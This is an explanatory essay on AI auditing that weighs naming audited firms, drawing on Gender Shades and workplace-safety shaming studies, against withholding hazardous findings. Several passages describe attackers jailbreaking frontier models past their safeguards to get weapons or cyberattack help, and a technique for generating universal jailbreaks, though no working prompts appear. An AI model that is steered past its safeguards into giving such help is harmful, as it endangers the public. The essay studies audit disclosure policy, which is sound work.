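# Naming Audited AI Firms and Withholding Hazardous Audit Findings

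## What an audit finding contains and who can be told

In an AI audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system examines the system, or the company that develops it, and produces findings. In Gender Shades, a 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face classifiers misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that for under $300 an attacker could reliably bypass the safeguards of either of two leading AI models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

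Buolamwini and Gebru could publish all their findings without endangering anyone, and the publicity put pressure on the companies they named. FAR.AI was in a harder position because attackers could use the same prompts its testers had used to defeat a model's safeguards. People still disagree about how much of such a finding to publish and who should receive the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, listed this among the open questions in its February 2026 summary of a discussion among national institutes.

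### Who audits, and what they can see

Many auditors are outsiders who use the same product as everyone else. They type in prompts or upload photographs and record the outputs. Researchers call this black-box access because the auditor sees the system's outputs but not how it produces them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access, because AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, the method works whatever a system's internals look like, and the results match how the system behaves in practice. An accountability audit is one that outsiders conduct without the firm's consent and publish to put pressure on it. Gender Shades is the best-known example.

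Auditors who see only a system's outputs miss a lot, though. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish two deeper kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training sets), and lets an auditor mount stronger attacks or train the model further to see what it can do. Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documentation and the firm's own test results, which help an auditor learn how the firm built the system and where to aim the tests. Casper, Bucknall and Chan conclude that readers need to know which access the auditor had to interpret an audit properly.

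A frontier audit is a third party's examination of one of the most capable models or of its developer's safety practices. The third party, called the evaluator, usually gets any access beyond the public product from the firm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says firms invite evaluators in to confirm the firms' own claims, add methodological independence and supplement their expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models before release, in versions as close as possible to the configuration that users will get, and has published its own reports separately from the developers. Embedded assessments give evaluators more access, similar to an employee's, usually on the company's premises.

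Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that give assessors deeper access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect inside information to matter more over time, partly because developers might run their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them.

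Government institutes also audit. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They have coaxed AI systems into giving instructions for chemical and biological weapons and into planning cyberattacks. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, which makes it closer to an invited evaluator than to an inspector with powers of entry.

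Auditors with more access could also leak more. Someone testing a vendor's software with a web browser and a folder of photographs learns nothing about how the vendor trained it, while an evaluator working inside the company will come across trade secrets without looking for them. So a firm has the most reasons, good and bad, to want a say over the report when the audit goes deepest.

### The parts of a finding

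An audit finding has at least six parts, and an auditor can release some and withhold the rest.

| Part | Audit of a face classifier | Audit of a model's weapons safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| That an audit took place | Someone tested gender classifiers | Someone tested the safeguards |
| The firm's name | The vendor | The developer |
| The verdict | The software works worse for darker-skinned women | An attacker can get past the safeguards |
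| The score | The error rate for each group | The money or hours an attacker needs |
| The method | Which photographs, and who labelled them how | Which attack techniques, in what order |
| The working material | The photographs and the software's answers | Prompts that defeat the safeguards, and the advice they unlock |

Auditors already disclose different parts of this list. The Star's sentence on what the UK institute found gives names and a verdict, reporting major safety gaps in every leading model tested, including Claude and Gemini. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a score, a fortyfold difference, without naming a model. Its researchers found that the best-defended models now take longer and more sophisticated attacks to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). FAR.AI gave names, verdicts and prices together.

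*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four degrees of public disclosure that follow the same order. The public may be told nothing, told that a review took place (with the developer, purpose and dates), given a summary of the findings, or given a detailed report with the evidence behind them. The paper warns that the second option can create a false sense of security if people take a firm's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate.

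Each row of the right-hand column can be tested by whether it would help somebody do harm. Knowing that an audit took place, or which developer was audited, doesn't help an attacker. An attacker learns from the verdict that some way past the safeguards exists, and from the score roughly how much effort it takes. That may help in choosing a target, which is a serious objection to naming firms, but the attacker still has to find the way past the safeguards.

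The method is the first part of a finding that can be dangerous to publish, and only some of it is. Under the template in *Audit Cards* (2025), auditors report their level of access, their time and computing resources, how the firm selected them, how they were compensated and what conflicts of interest they have. Readers need these details to judge the result, and none of them helps anyone build a weapon. Describing the attack itself is riskier. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that full publication of a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". The risk depends largely on how much detail is published. In February 2026 the UK institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which are reusable prompt techniques that each unlock most harmful requests in a whole subject area.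 Announcing that such a technique exists is much safer than publishing a working copy.

An audit's working material is hazardous on its own. Anyone can use a jailbreak prompt, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Test questions can also be dangerous, even before a model answers them. The Canadian institute points out that evaluations of weapons knowledge may need detailed question-and-answer pairs on how to make weapons.

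The same exercise on the left-hand column turns up almost nothing. Publishing the photographs and the scoring method lets other researchers repeat the test and lets the vendor check it. Someone could conceivably use knowledge of a recognition system's blind spots to evade it, but a table of wrong guesses about gender reveals very little about them. The photographs do raise a privacy concern, which calls for a different kind of care.

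### Information hazards and the other reasons for secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, such as a nerve agent recipe that doesn't work, even if it misleads people.

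Bostrom's many kinds of information hazard include a firm's loss of intellectual property to a competitor and the damage that embarrassing facts do to a reputation. By that definition, Gender Shades was hazardous to the companies it named, and the term no longer distinguishes instructions for making a weapon from a bad review. For audits, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as true information whose spread enables someone to do harm. Bostrom offers some support for this. He notes that information sometimes lets people harm rightly, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, and he would not call that a risk except from the criminal's point of view. A vendor that loses customers because an audit described its product accurately has broken no law, but its loss is likewise a risk only from its own point of view.

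He also says that he is cataloguing these hazards, not weighing them against the benefits of openness. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore identifies a kind of harm to consider when deciding whether to publish it, but doesn't settle the decision.

The other reasons for secrecy protect different people. Keeping trade secrets protects the firm from its rivals, which is a legitimate concern because an evaluator who reviews training methods sees things a competitor would pay for. Secrecy can also limit the firm's legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues explain that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted documents may become open to compelled disclosure once the firm has shared them with an outsider, which gives its lawyers a reason to withhold documents even from an evaluator who never intends to publish them. Keeping personal data secret protects individuals, such as employees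 whose messages appear in a log or people in a photograph.

Auditors also have their own reason to withhold test questions. If the questions become public, developers' later models may train on them and score well without being any better, a problem known as contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. The same concern applies to harmless quizzes and tests of weapons knowledge.

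Firms may also want to withhold findings to avoid embarrassment. They may fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties, and Charnock and colleagues give a plausible example of how this fear could lead to pressure to leave a near miss out of a report because it caused no actual harm, although it exposed an important weakness. Avoiding embarrassment is the one motive that almost nobody defends in public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

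These categories are clear in principle, but an outside reader cannot tell which one applies to a redacted passage. A firm that wants to hide something embarrassing therefore has a strong incentive to call it dangerous. The reasons can also overlap. A flaw in a monitoring system may be useful to an attacker, commercially sensitive and embarrassing all at once, in which case even an honest redaction also benefits the firm.

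### Accountability needs a forum

If the aim were only to repair faults, an auditor could report them privately to the developer, but accountability requires more. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, writing about European public bodies, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

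The definition excludes simply publishing information, because transparency doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. It also excludes issuing a press release, which gives nobody a chance to ask questions. Bovens counts the possibility of consequences as essential, but they may be informal, and the forum need not impose any. His example of informal consequences is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, who faced formal court proceedings and whose public career was wrecked by bad publicity. The obligation to explain oneself may also be informal or even self-imposed, and he lists voluntary audits as an example.

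He adds that the consequences may come from someone other than the body that found the fault. Ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy, and they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. AI auditors likewise cannot fine a developer or stop a release, so a finding has force only if it reaches somebody who can, or who can at least make the developer uncomfortable.

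Several forums could play that part for an AI company:

- The public, mostly through the press, can ask questions and damage a reputation.
- Customers can take their business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues expect companies and government agencies to lean on shared audits because few of them can test a frontier model themselves.
- Investors, and insurers alongside them, can withhold money or cover.
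- The board can question managers and overrule them.
- A regulator may have powers to investigate and to order repairs.
- Courts can award damages, and can compel a firm to hand over documents.

Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and judge by different standards. A hospital choosing between two AI products needs the names and the verdicts, while an insurer would want the score. If a developer denies the verdict, a regulator or judge may need the method and the evidence, possibly including the prompts that worked. The case for informing the general public is the weakest. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, although head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public.

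The Canadian institute sorts recipients differently, by how much they can safely be told. The public receives the least, followed by trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and then the developers themselves, who may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. The developer is the only recipient that is not a forum, because its own conduct is in question. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a comparable body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body is an awkward middle case. It is a forum because it can demand explanations from managers, but directors have their own reasons to keep bad news inside the company.

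## The case for naming firms

Supporters of naming don't expect much from private persuasion, because vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models and data to themselves and little reason to tell outsiders where their products fail. Raji and Buolamwini therefore argue in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the pressure to fix a biased system has to come from outside the company.

An auditor who reports errors at "vendor A" and "vendor B" puts hardly any pressure on those companies to fix them. Vendor A's customers can't tell that the finding concerns them, and journalists have no company to ask for comment. Naming a single firm is better, but Raji and Buolamwini think it still loses much of the effect, because the firm's rivals aren't under scrutiny. If the auditor names several competitors and tests them all on the same material, each knows the others have seen its results. A company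 that does nothing may then have to explain to buyers why its competitors are announcing fixes and it isn't.

Another argument for naming firms holds even if none of them improve. People who buy a system, and people it is used on, need to know which system the findings are about. A town council, for example, can't do much with a finding that identifies a company only as "vendor B". On the web page for MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project, Buolamwini wrote that the police should not use facial analysis systems that nobody has publicly audited for accuracy across groups. She also wanted citizens to have a chance to decide whether their town should use the technology at all.

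### What Gender Shades measured

Buolamwini started by running her profile picture through four facial analysis demonstrations. Two failed to detect a face and the other two got her gender wrong. She wanted to know whether these errors were specific to her photograph.

The existing collections of test photographs couldn't be used to answer that, because they mostly showed people with lighter skin (79.6% in one widely used set and 86.2% in another). For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the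 other three as "darker".

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold to software developers. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market. Face++ was a Chinese company, which let the researchers check an earlier finding that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where they were developed. They left out Google because it offered no public gender classifier at the time.

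Overall, the three products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly, but their errors were very unevenly spread. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, compared with 0.0%, 0.8% and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so a vendor could have blamed the photographs for the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's mistakes in that group were on darker-skinned women. The researchers were more cautious about the underlying cause. They thought darker skin might not be fully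 responsible, because it could go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the vendors' training data.

In December 2017, Buolamwini sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in a version of the paper that left out the company names (one account gives the 19th, another the 22nd). The New York Times ran the story on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. The sequence resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, where researchers tell the affected firm first and the public after a fixed delay. IBM thanked the researchers and described a new version of its product. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Face++ had not replied by 6 February.

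### The re-audit

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the current versions of the three products. They also tested two vendors that Gender Shades had left out, Amazon and a small face recognition company called Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Firm | Named in Gender Shades | Spring 2017 | August 2018 | Fall in percentage points |
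|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% | Unknown |

The set contains about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product now got roughly four of them wrong and Amazon's roughly 85. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps between the two groups looked much like those at the named firms a year earlier.

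IBM released its new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. IBM improved the least, and its product still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. No firm's results got worse elsewhere. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and the already low rate for lighter-skinned men stayed level or dropped slightly.

The strongest piece of evidence for naming firms in AI is that all three named firms fixed a large part of the fault within about seven months, without a court or regulator ordering them to.

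### How publicity becomes pressure

The account that Raji and Buolamwini give has several steps, and they rest on different amounts of evidence.

The case for naming firms begins with the shared test. Every product was given the same portraits and had to choose between the same two answers, so no company could say its photographs were harder. The paper also described the test in enough detail for IBM to rebuild it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its new version, while Raji and Buolamwini later measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted whichever label the software scored higher. Outsiders could see this difference and judge it, which they could not have done if only IBM had known the test.

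A side-by-side comparison can show that better results were possible, which a single score can't. In 2017 Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 14 points lower than IBM's on the same photographs, so IBM could hardly claim that nobody could do better. Some evaluators of the most capable AI models deliberately avoid such comparisons.

The press then carries the result to people who don't read conference papers. The headline in The New York Times was "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and the researchers had prepared a video, summary charts and a website to go with the paper. Because the paper named the companies, the newspaper could report on Microsoft and IBM and not just on the technology.

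Naming firms also matters to their customers. The vendors sold classifiers to developers, who built them into their own products and would have passed the errors on to their users. Microsoft and IBM both responded by offering these developers advice and teaching material about fairness.

Campaigners and legislators used the findings too. Shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. Cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned the technology amid campaigns that civil liberties groups were already running.

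Raji and Buolamwini document the letters, the headlines and the new product versions, but they infer the competitive pressure. Their evidence on what happened inside the companies comes from blog posts, press releases and a few media statements, so it doesn't show that a manager approved a repair because a rival had done better, or that a customer left. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions a day apart, which could mean they were watching each other or could be a coincidence.

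### Whether naming caused the improvement

Five firms is a small sample, and nobody randomly assigned them to be named or left out. Several factors other than publicity could explain at least part of the difference in the table.

The most serious gap is the lack of 2017 error rates for Amazon and Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini say they can draw no conclusion about how fast the unnamed firms were improving. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have been 32% in 2017, in which case it had barely moved, or it might have been 50%. They also did not choose the two companies as a neutral comparison group. They included Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original findings. So Kairos, at least, was already feeling some of the publicity, though the comparison treats it as unaffected.

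IBM's case raises a different difficulty. IBM told the researchers that it had been working for the previous nine months on a much more accurate service, using new training data. Counting back from the turn of the year, that work began in the spring of 2017, well before Buolamwini sent anyone her results. Companies do say such things when a critic exposes a problem, but the claim is believable because IBM released the new version so soon after hearing about the audit that it would have been hard to start from scratch. Naming IBM may have changed little more than the release date or the attention the company paid to darker-skinned women. This explanation fits Microsoft and Face++ less well, since they took about half a year to update. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

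Other pressures were also at work. Algorithmic bias was becoming a public issue in 2017 and 2018, and face analysis was improving generally as vendors gathered more varied photographs. But if general progress were the whole explanation, Amazon would probably have improved too, since it had money and engineers comparable to those of IBM and Microsoft. Its error rate of 31.37% was close to that of the worst named firm before the audit.

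Firms could also have tuned their products to the test. Buolamwini had not given the portraits to any company or published them before the re-audit, so no firm could train on the set itself. But parliamentary portraits are on government websites, and a vendor that collected a few thousand of them would do well on this test without necessarily doing well on passport photographs or security camera images. Raji and Buolamwini raise this possibility themselves and call for a second, separate set of balanced photographs.

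Better gender classification didn't mean that the whole field had improved. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry, on verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were between 10 and 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The named firms had improved at gender classification, the task on which the auditors had embarrassed them. IBM's fix caused another problem. To correct the imbalance, the company assembled a large collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

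The evidence makes it likely that naming sped up the repairs at Microsoft and Face++ and led all three firms to focus on the women for whom their products worked worst. The fall of 17.7 to 30.4 points is the total change from all causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of naming.

### Amazon's reply and the 2020 pause

Amazon came out worst in the re-audit and disputed the result. The trade press covered the January 2019 publication as a fight, as the title of Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* suggests. Matt Wood, who was in charge of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, said the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, but had drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches one face to another. He also said they had used an outdated version of the software and ignored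 the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police forces. He said Amazon's own test at that threshold, on parliamentary portraits and a much larger collection of faces, had produced no false matches.

Wood was right that guessing gender and matching faces are different tasks, as Buolamwini had explained on the project page a year earlier. An error rate for guessing gender is weak direct evidence of how often the police would get the wrong suspect. But it is some evidence of the company's habits, because a vendor that hasn't noticed a 31-point gap in one product may not have looked for one in another. NIST results later that year showed racial gaps in face matching as well.

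The complaint about versions applies to any audit of software that its maker can change at any time. Auditors can answer it by testing again, and Amazon could have helped them by publishing its own test in enough detail to repeat. A 99% threshold does reduce false matches, but it protects a suspect only if the police officer running the search uses it. IBM had already disagreed with the auditors over the same scoring question, whether the error rate should cover every face or only those for which the software reports high confidence.

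Amazon didn't change its policy on selling facial recognition software to police in 2019. It had already told the American Civil Liberties Union, which had run its own test of the software, that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. In June 2020, after protests against racism and police violence had spread across the United States, three companies acted within days of one another. IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft said it would not let the police use its products until Congress had passed a law, and Amazon announced that it was pausing police use for at least a year.

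The withdrawals followed protests about policing, not software, so it would be a stretch to credit the audits with them. Still, police used many of the companies' products, and the companies chose to withdraw face recognition. By then, two years of published error rates had led legislators and reporters to connect face recognition with race, and a company looking for a gesture in June 2020 would have known that this product was the liability. On that reading, naming can create a record that has its effect later, when someone with more power than an auditor takes an interest. The theory is hard to test, and a defender of naming shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

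### What other industries show

Economists have studied publicity with many more than five firms. The best evidence comes from US workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, issues a press release naming an employer when its fine for safety violations passes a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Most regions adopted this policy in 2009.

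The cutoff creates something close to an experiment. Factories fined just above and just below it are probably about equally dangerous, but those above it are much more likely to end up in the local newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to show that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He found that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. An ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

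The 73% is less precise than it looks. OSHA followed its own rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Johnson therefore estimated the effect of a press release by dividing the difference he observed, 0.40 violations per inspection, by 0.24. The result is a reduction of 1.68 violations, against an average of 2.3. Johnson's online appendix reports a standard error of 0.64, so a reduction of about a fifth would also be compatible with the data. The effect shrinks with distance, to 0.66 violations within 50 kilometres, but that estimate is more precise because it uses far more inspections.

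Johnson's findings on who responds matter more for AI than the headline number. Violations also fell for safety rules that the named employer hadn't broken, so nearby managers seem to have feared being named next, and weren't merely learning what inspectors were looking for. Publicity could drive customers away. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavourings a week after OSHA publicised widespread violations there. A former head of OSHA also recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

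However, the effect depended on workers having some power. In areas where many workplaces had unions, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within ten kilometres. Where few did, the estimate was almost exactly zero. Johnson's explanation is that unions let employees use bad publicity as an argument with their employers.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that the same announcements also work by prompting employees to report violations. They studied 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023, comparing counties where a violation had led to a press release with counties in the same state where the fine had fallen short of the cutoff. After a press release, tips from employees in the same industry rose by about 15%, or roughly 400 extra tips in total over six months. Inspections triggered by tips rose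 by about 14%, and OSHA found more violations and imposed larger fines. Injury rates were lower over the following two years.

Tips rose only when news outlets covered the press release, only in states with high union membership, and mostly when the text mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. The increase disappeared after about six months. This evidence suggests that attention will fade if an auditor publishes only once.

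The workplace studies also complicate the use of Amazon and Kairos as a comparison group. If naming one firm makes its unnamed neighbours behave better, Amazon and Kairos may have improved because of Gender Shades, and comparing the named firms with them would understate the effect of publicity. Johnson's evidence is weaker for the named workplace than for its neighbours. Violations at the named workplace fell in later inspections, but when he left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the fall shrank by more than half and he could no longer distinguish it from chance. The facial analysis market showed the opposite pattern, with clear gains at the named firms and no visible sign of them elsewhere. One possible reason is that OSHA could also fine neighbouring employers, whereas nobody could fine Amazon for gender classification errors.

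The main warning comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for individual hospitals and surgeons. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They found that patients became better matched to hospitals, as the publishers had hoped, but that providers also shifted surgery towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the published death rates. The economists concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run, because spending rose and health worsened, particularly among the sickest.

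The states adjusted the published rates for how ill each hospital's patients were, but this didn't solve the problem, because a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the formula leaves out. Any published score that lets a firm choose its own cases encourages it to avoid the hard ones. IBM's figure of 3.46% covered only the faces on which its software was most confident, which are the easier cases. The auditors' own method had a smaller version of this weakness. Raji and Buolamwini left out faces that a product failed to detect, so a vendor could have lowered its error rate by making its software give up on difficult faces. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, but an auditor who plans to name firms should count refusals and failures to answer alongside mistakes, so that firms can't easily use them to look better.

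### How often audits of AI have consequences

Gender Shades is the standard example, but it may not be typical. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, most of them audits and some of them commentary on auditing. They also looked at audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They concluded that it is "fairly uncommon" for an audit to lead a company to change a product or policy or recall a system, or to lead a government to set a standard or ban a use. They also concluded that AI auditing lags behind more mature audit industries in this respect.

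Raji is a co-author, so the warning doesn't come from an opponent of public audits. Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference to an audit's design, method and institutional setting. Outside auditors keep their independence by working without a contract, but they have no legal protection and may face retaliation or attacks on their methods once they publish, as happened in the dispute with Amazon.

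The sample probably makes audits look somewhat less effective than they are. It leaves out journals such as Science and Nature, where an audit with broad public interest might well appear, and companies don't always announce what made them change a product. Even so, several hundred papers and a short list of well-known successes suggest that naming a firm is usually not enough to make it change.

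*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same review, holding that real-world audits outside universities often lead to significant sanctions. Its example is the fine that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, imposed on TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The two assessments are compatible because the regulator had legal powers that two researchers testing systems on a set of portraits don't have. *Can AI be Accountable?* also discusses a warning from Birhane and colleagues about audit-washing, in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

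*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds cases in which outside criticism brought change. When users and researchers accused Twitter's image-cropping software of bias, the company published the code and offered prizes to people who found further faults. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave outside auditors the data and documents behind one of its algorithms. They found that the algorithm discriminated, and the affected students obtained redress. The case supports publishing audit results with names attached, but because DUO cooperated, it provides little evidence about whether an audit can force an unwilling company to act. The paper also notes that most AI audits are internal, so outsiders cannot count how many led to repairs.

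According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), most AI audits are still done only once, even though the systems change often and sometimes without notice. The paper cites Gender Shades as an exception. Its repeated rounds helped companies reduce their error rates, though errors remained. If publicity fades as quickly as it did in the workplace studies, the second round may matter as much as the first, because a company that expects to be named again has a reason to keep reducing its errors.

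The EU has since made naming routine for the largest platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, auditors examine each company and the reports are public. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) analysed how auditors assessed recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared at the end of 2024. The auditors used inconsistent methods, and some went into far more technical depth than others. They had taken their approach from audits of financial reporting and IT controls, where the thing being audited usually changes little. Every report names a company, but there is no common test for comparing, for example, how well TikTok and YouTube protect minors.

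## The case for withholding hazardous findings

A vendor embarrassed by Gender Shades could fix its software and ask for another test, but an auditor who publishes a method for causing harm cannot take it back, because readers keep their copies. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a dangerous technique. In practice, the least cautious person who knows the technique decides whether it gets out. If ten evaluators find the same way past a model's safeguards and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still post it.

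It usually takes many customers, reporters or legislators to make a named firm uncomfortable, but a published method for hurting people is dangerous if even one reader is willing and able to use it. If an evaluator gets a model to explain how to spread a disease, publishing the explanation could enable an attack even though nearly everyone who downloads the report will be a researcher, a journalist or a civil servant.

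Both points also apply to web browser flaws, which security researchers regularly publish. They can do so because somebody can fix the browser. The case for secrecy is much stronger when nobody can fix the problem.

### Harms that have no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also appealed to security practice, pointing out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several.

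Publishing flaws works well for software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users and remove the flaw completely. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publication gives them little. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves.

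They expected misuse of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can change with a software update.

Some findings from audits of frontier models remain dangerous even after the developer makes repairs. A jailbreak is fairly similar to a software bug, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can block the technique for everyone at once. The developer can also filter a model's answers about how to make a weapon, but an evaluator's transcript of the model's advice remains just as useful to an attacker. So a delay for repairs, as in coordinated disclosure, may make it safe to publish a jailbreak prompt but not the answer it produced.

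Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains from a publication. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Ready-made code helps the less skilled, while an original insight may help experts who had come close to finding it. This suggests that publishing a working prompt from an audit would help amateurs most and a well-funded state programme little.

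They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing about research papers, before today's models existed, and they deliberately left out every benefit of publication except security. That excluded the way openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, which is the purpose of publishing an audit.

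### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which true information can be dangerous, some of which bear on audits. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an audit, the equivalent is a transcript of weapons advice or a set of test questions with the answers. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Showing that something is possible can be enough to make a capable person try to repeat it.

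An attention hazard can exist even when the information is already public. Someone planning harm faces a huge number of possible methods, and anyone who points out the best ones saves them a long search. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. A frontier audit is an organised search for those vulnerabilities. Suppose an evaluator reported that a model was poor at nine steps in making a weapon and excellent at the tenth. The report would contain no instructions, but an attacker could learn from it which step to hand to the model.

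*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which a warning may have encouraged interest in biological weapons. The Geneva protocols repudiated these weapons, and Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought them useful. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Nobody can know what Japan or al-Qaeda would have done otherwise, but neither the treaty nor the public worry included instructions for making weapons.

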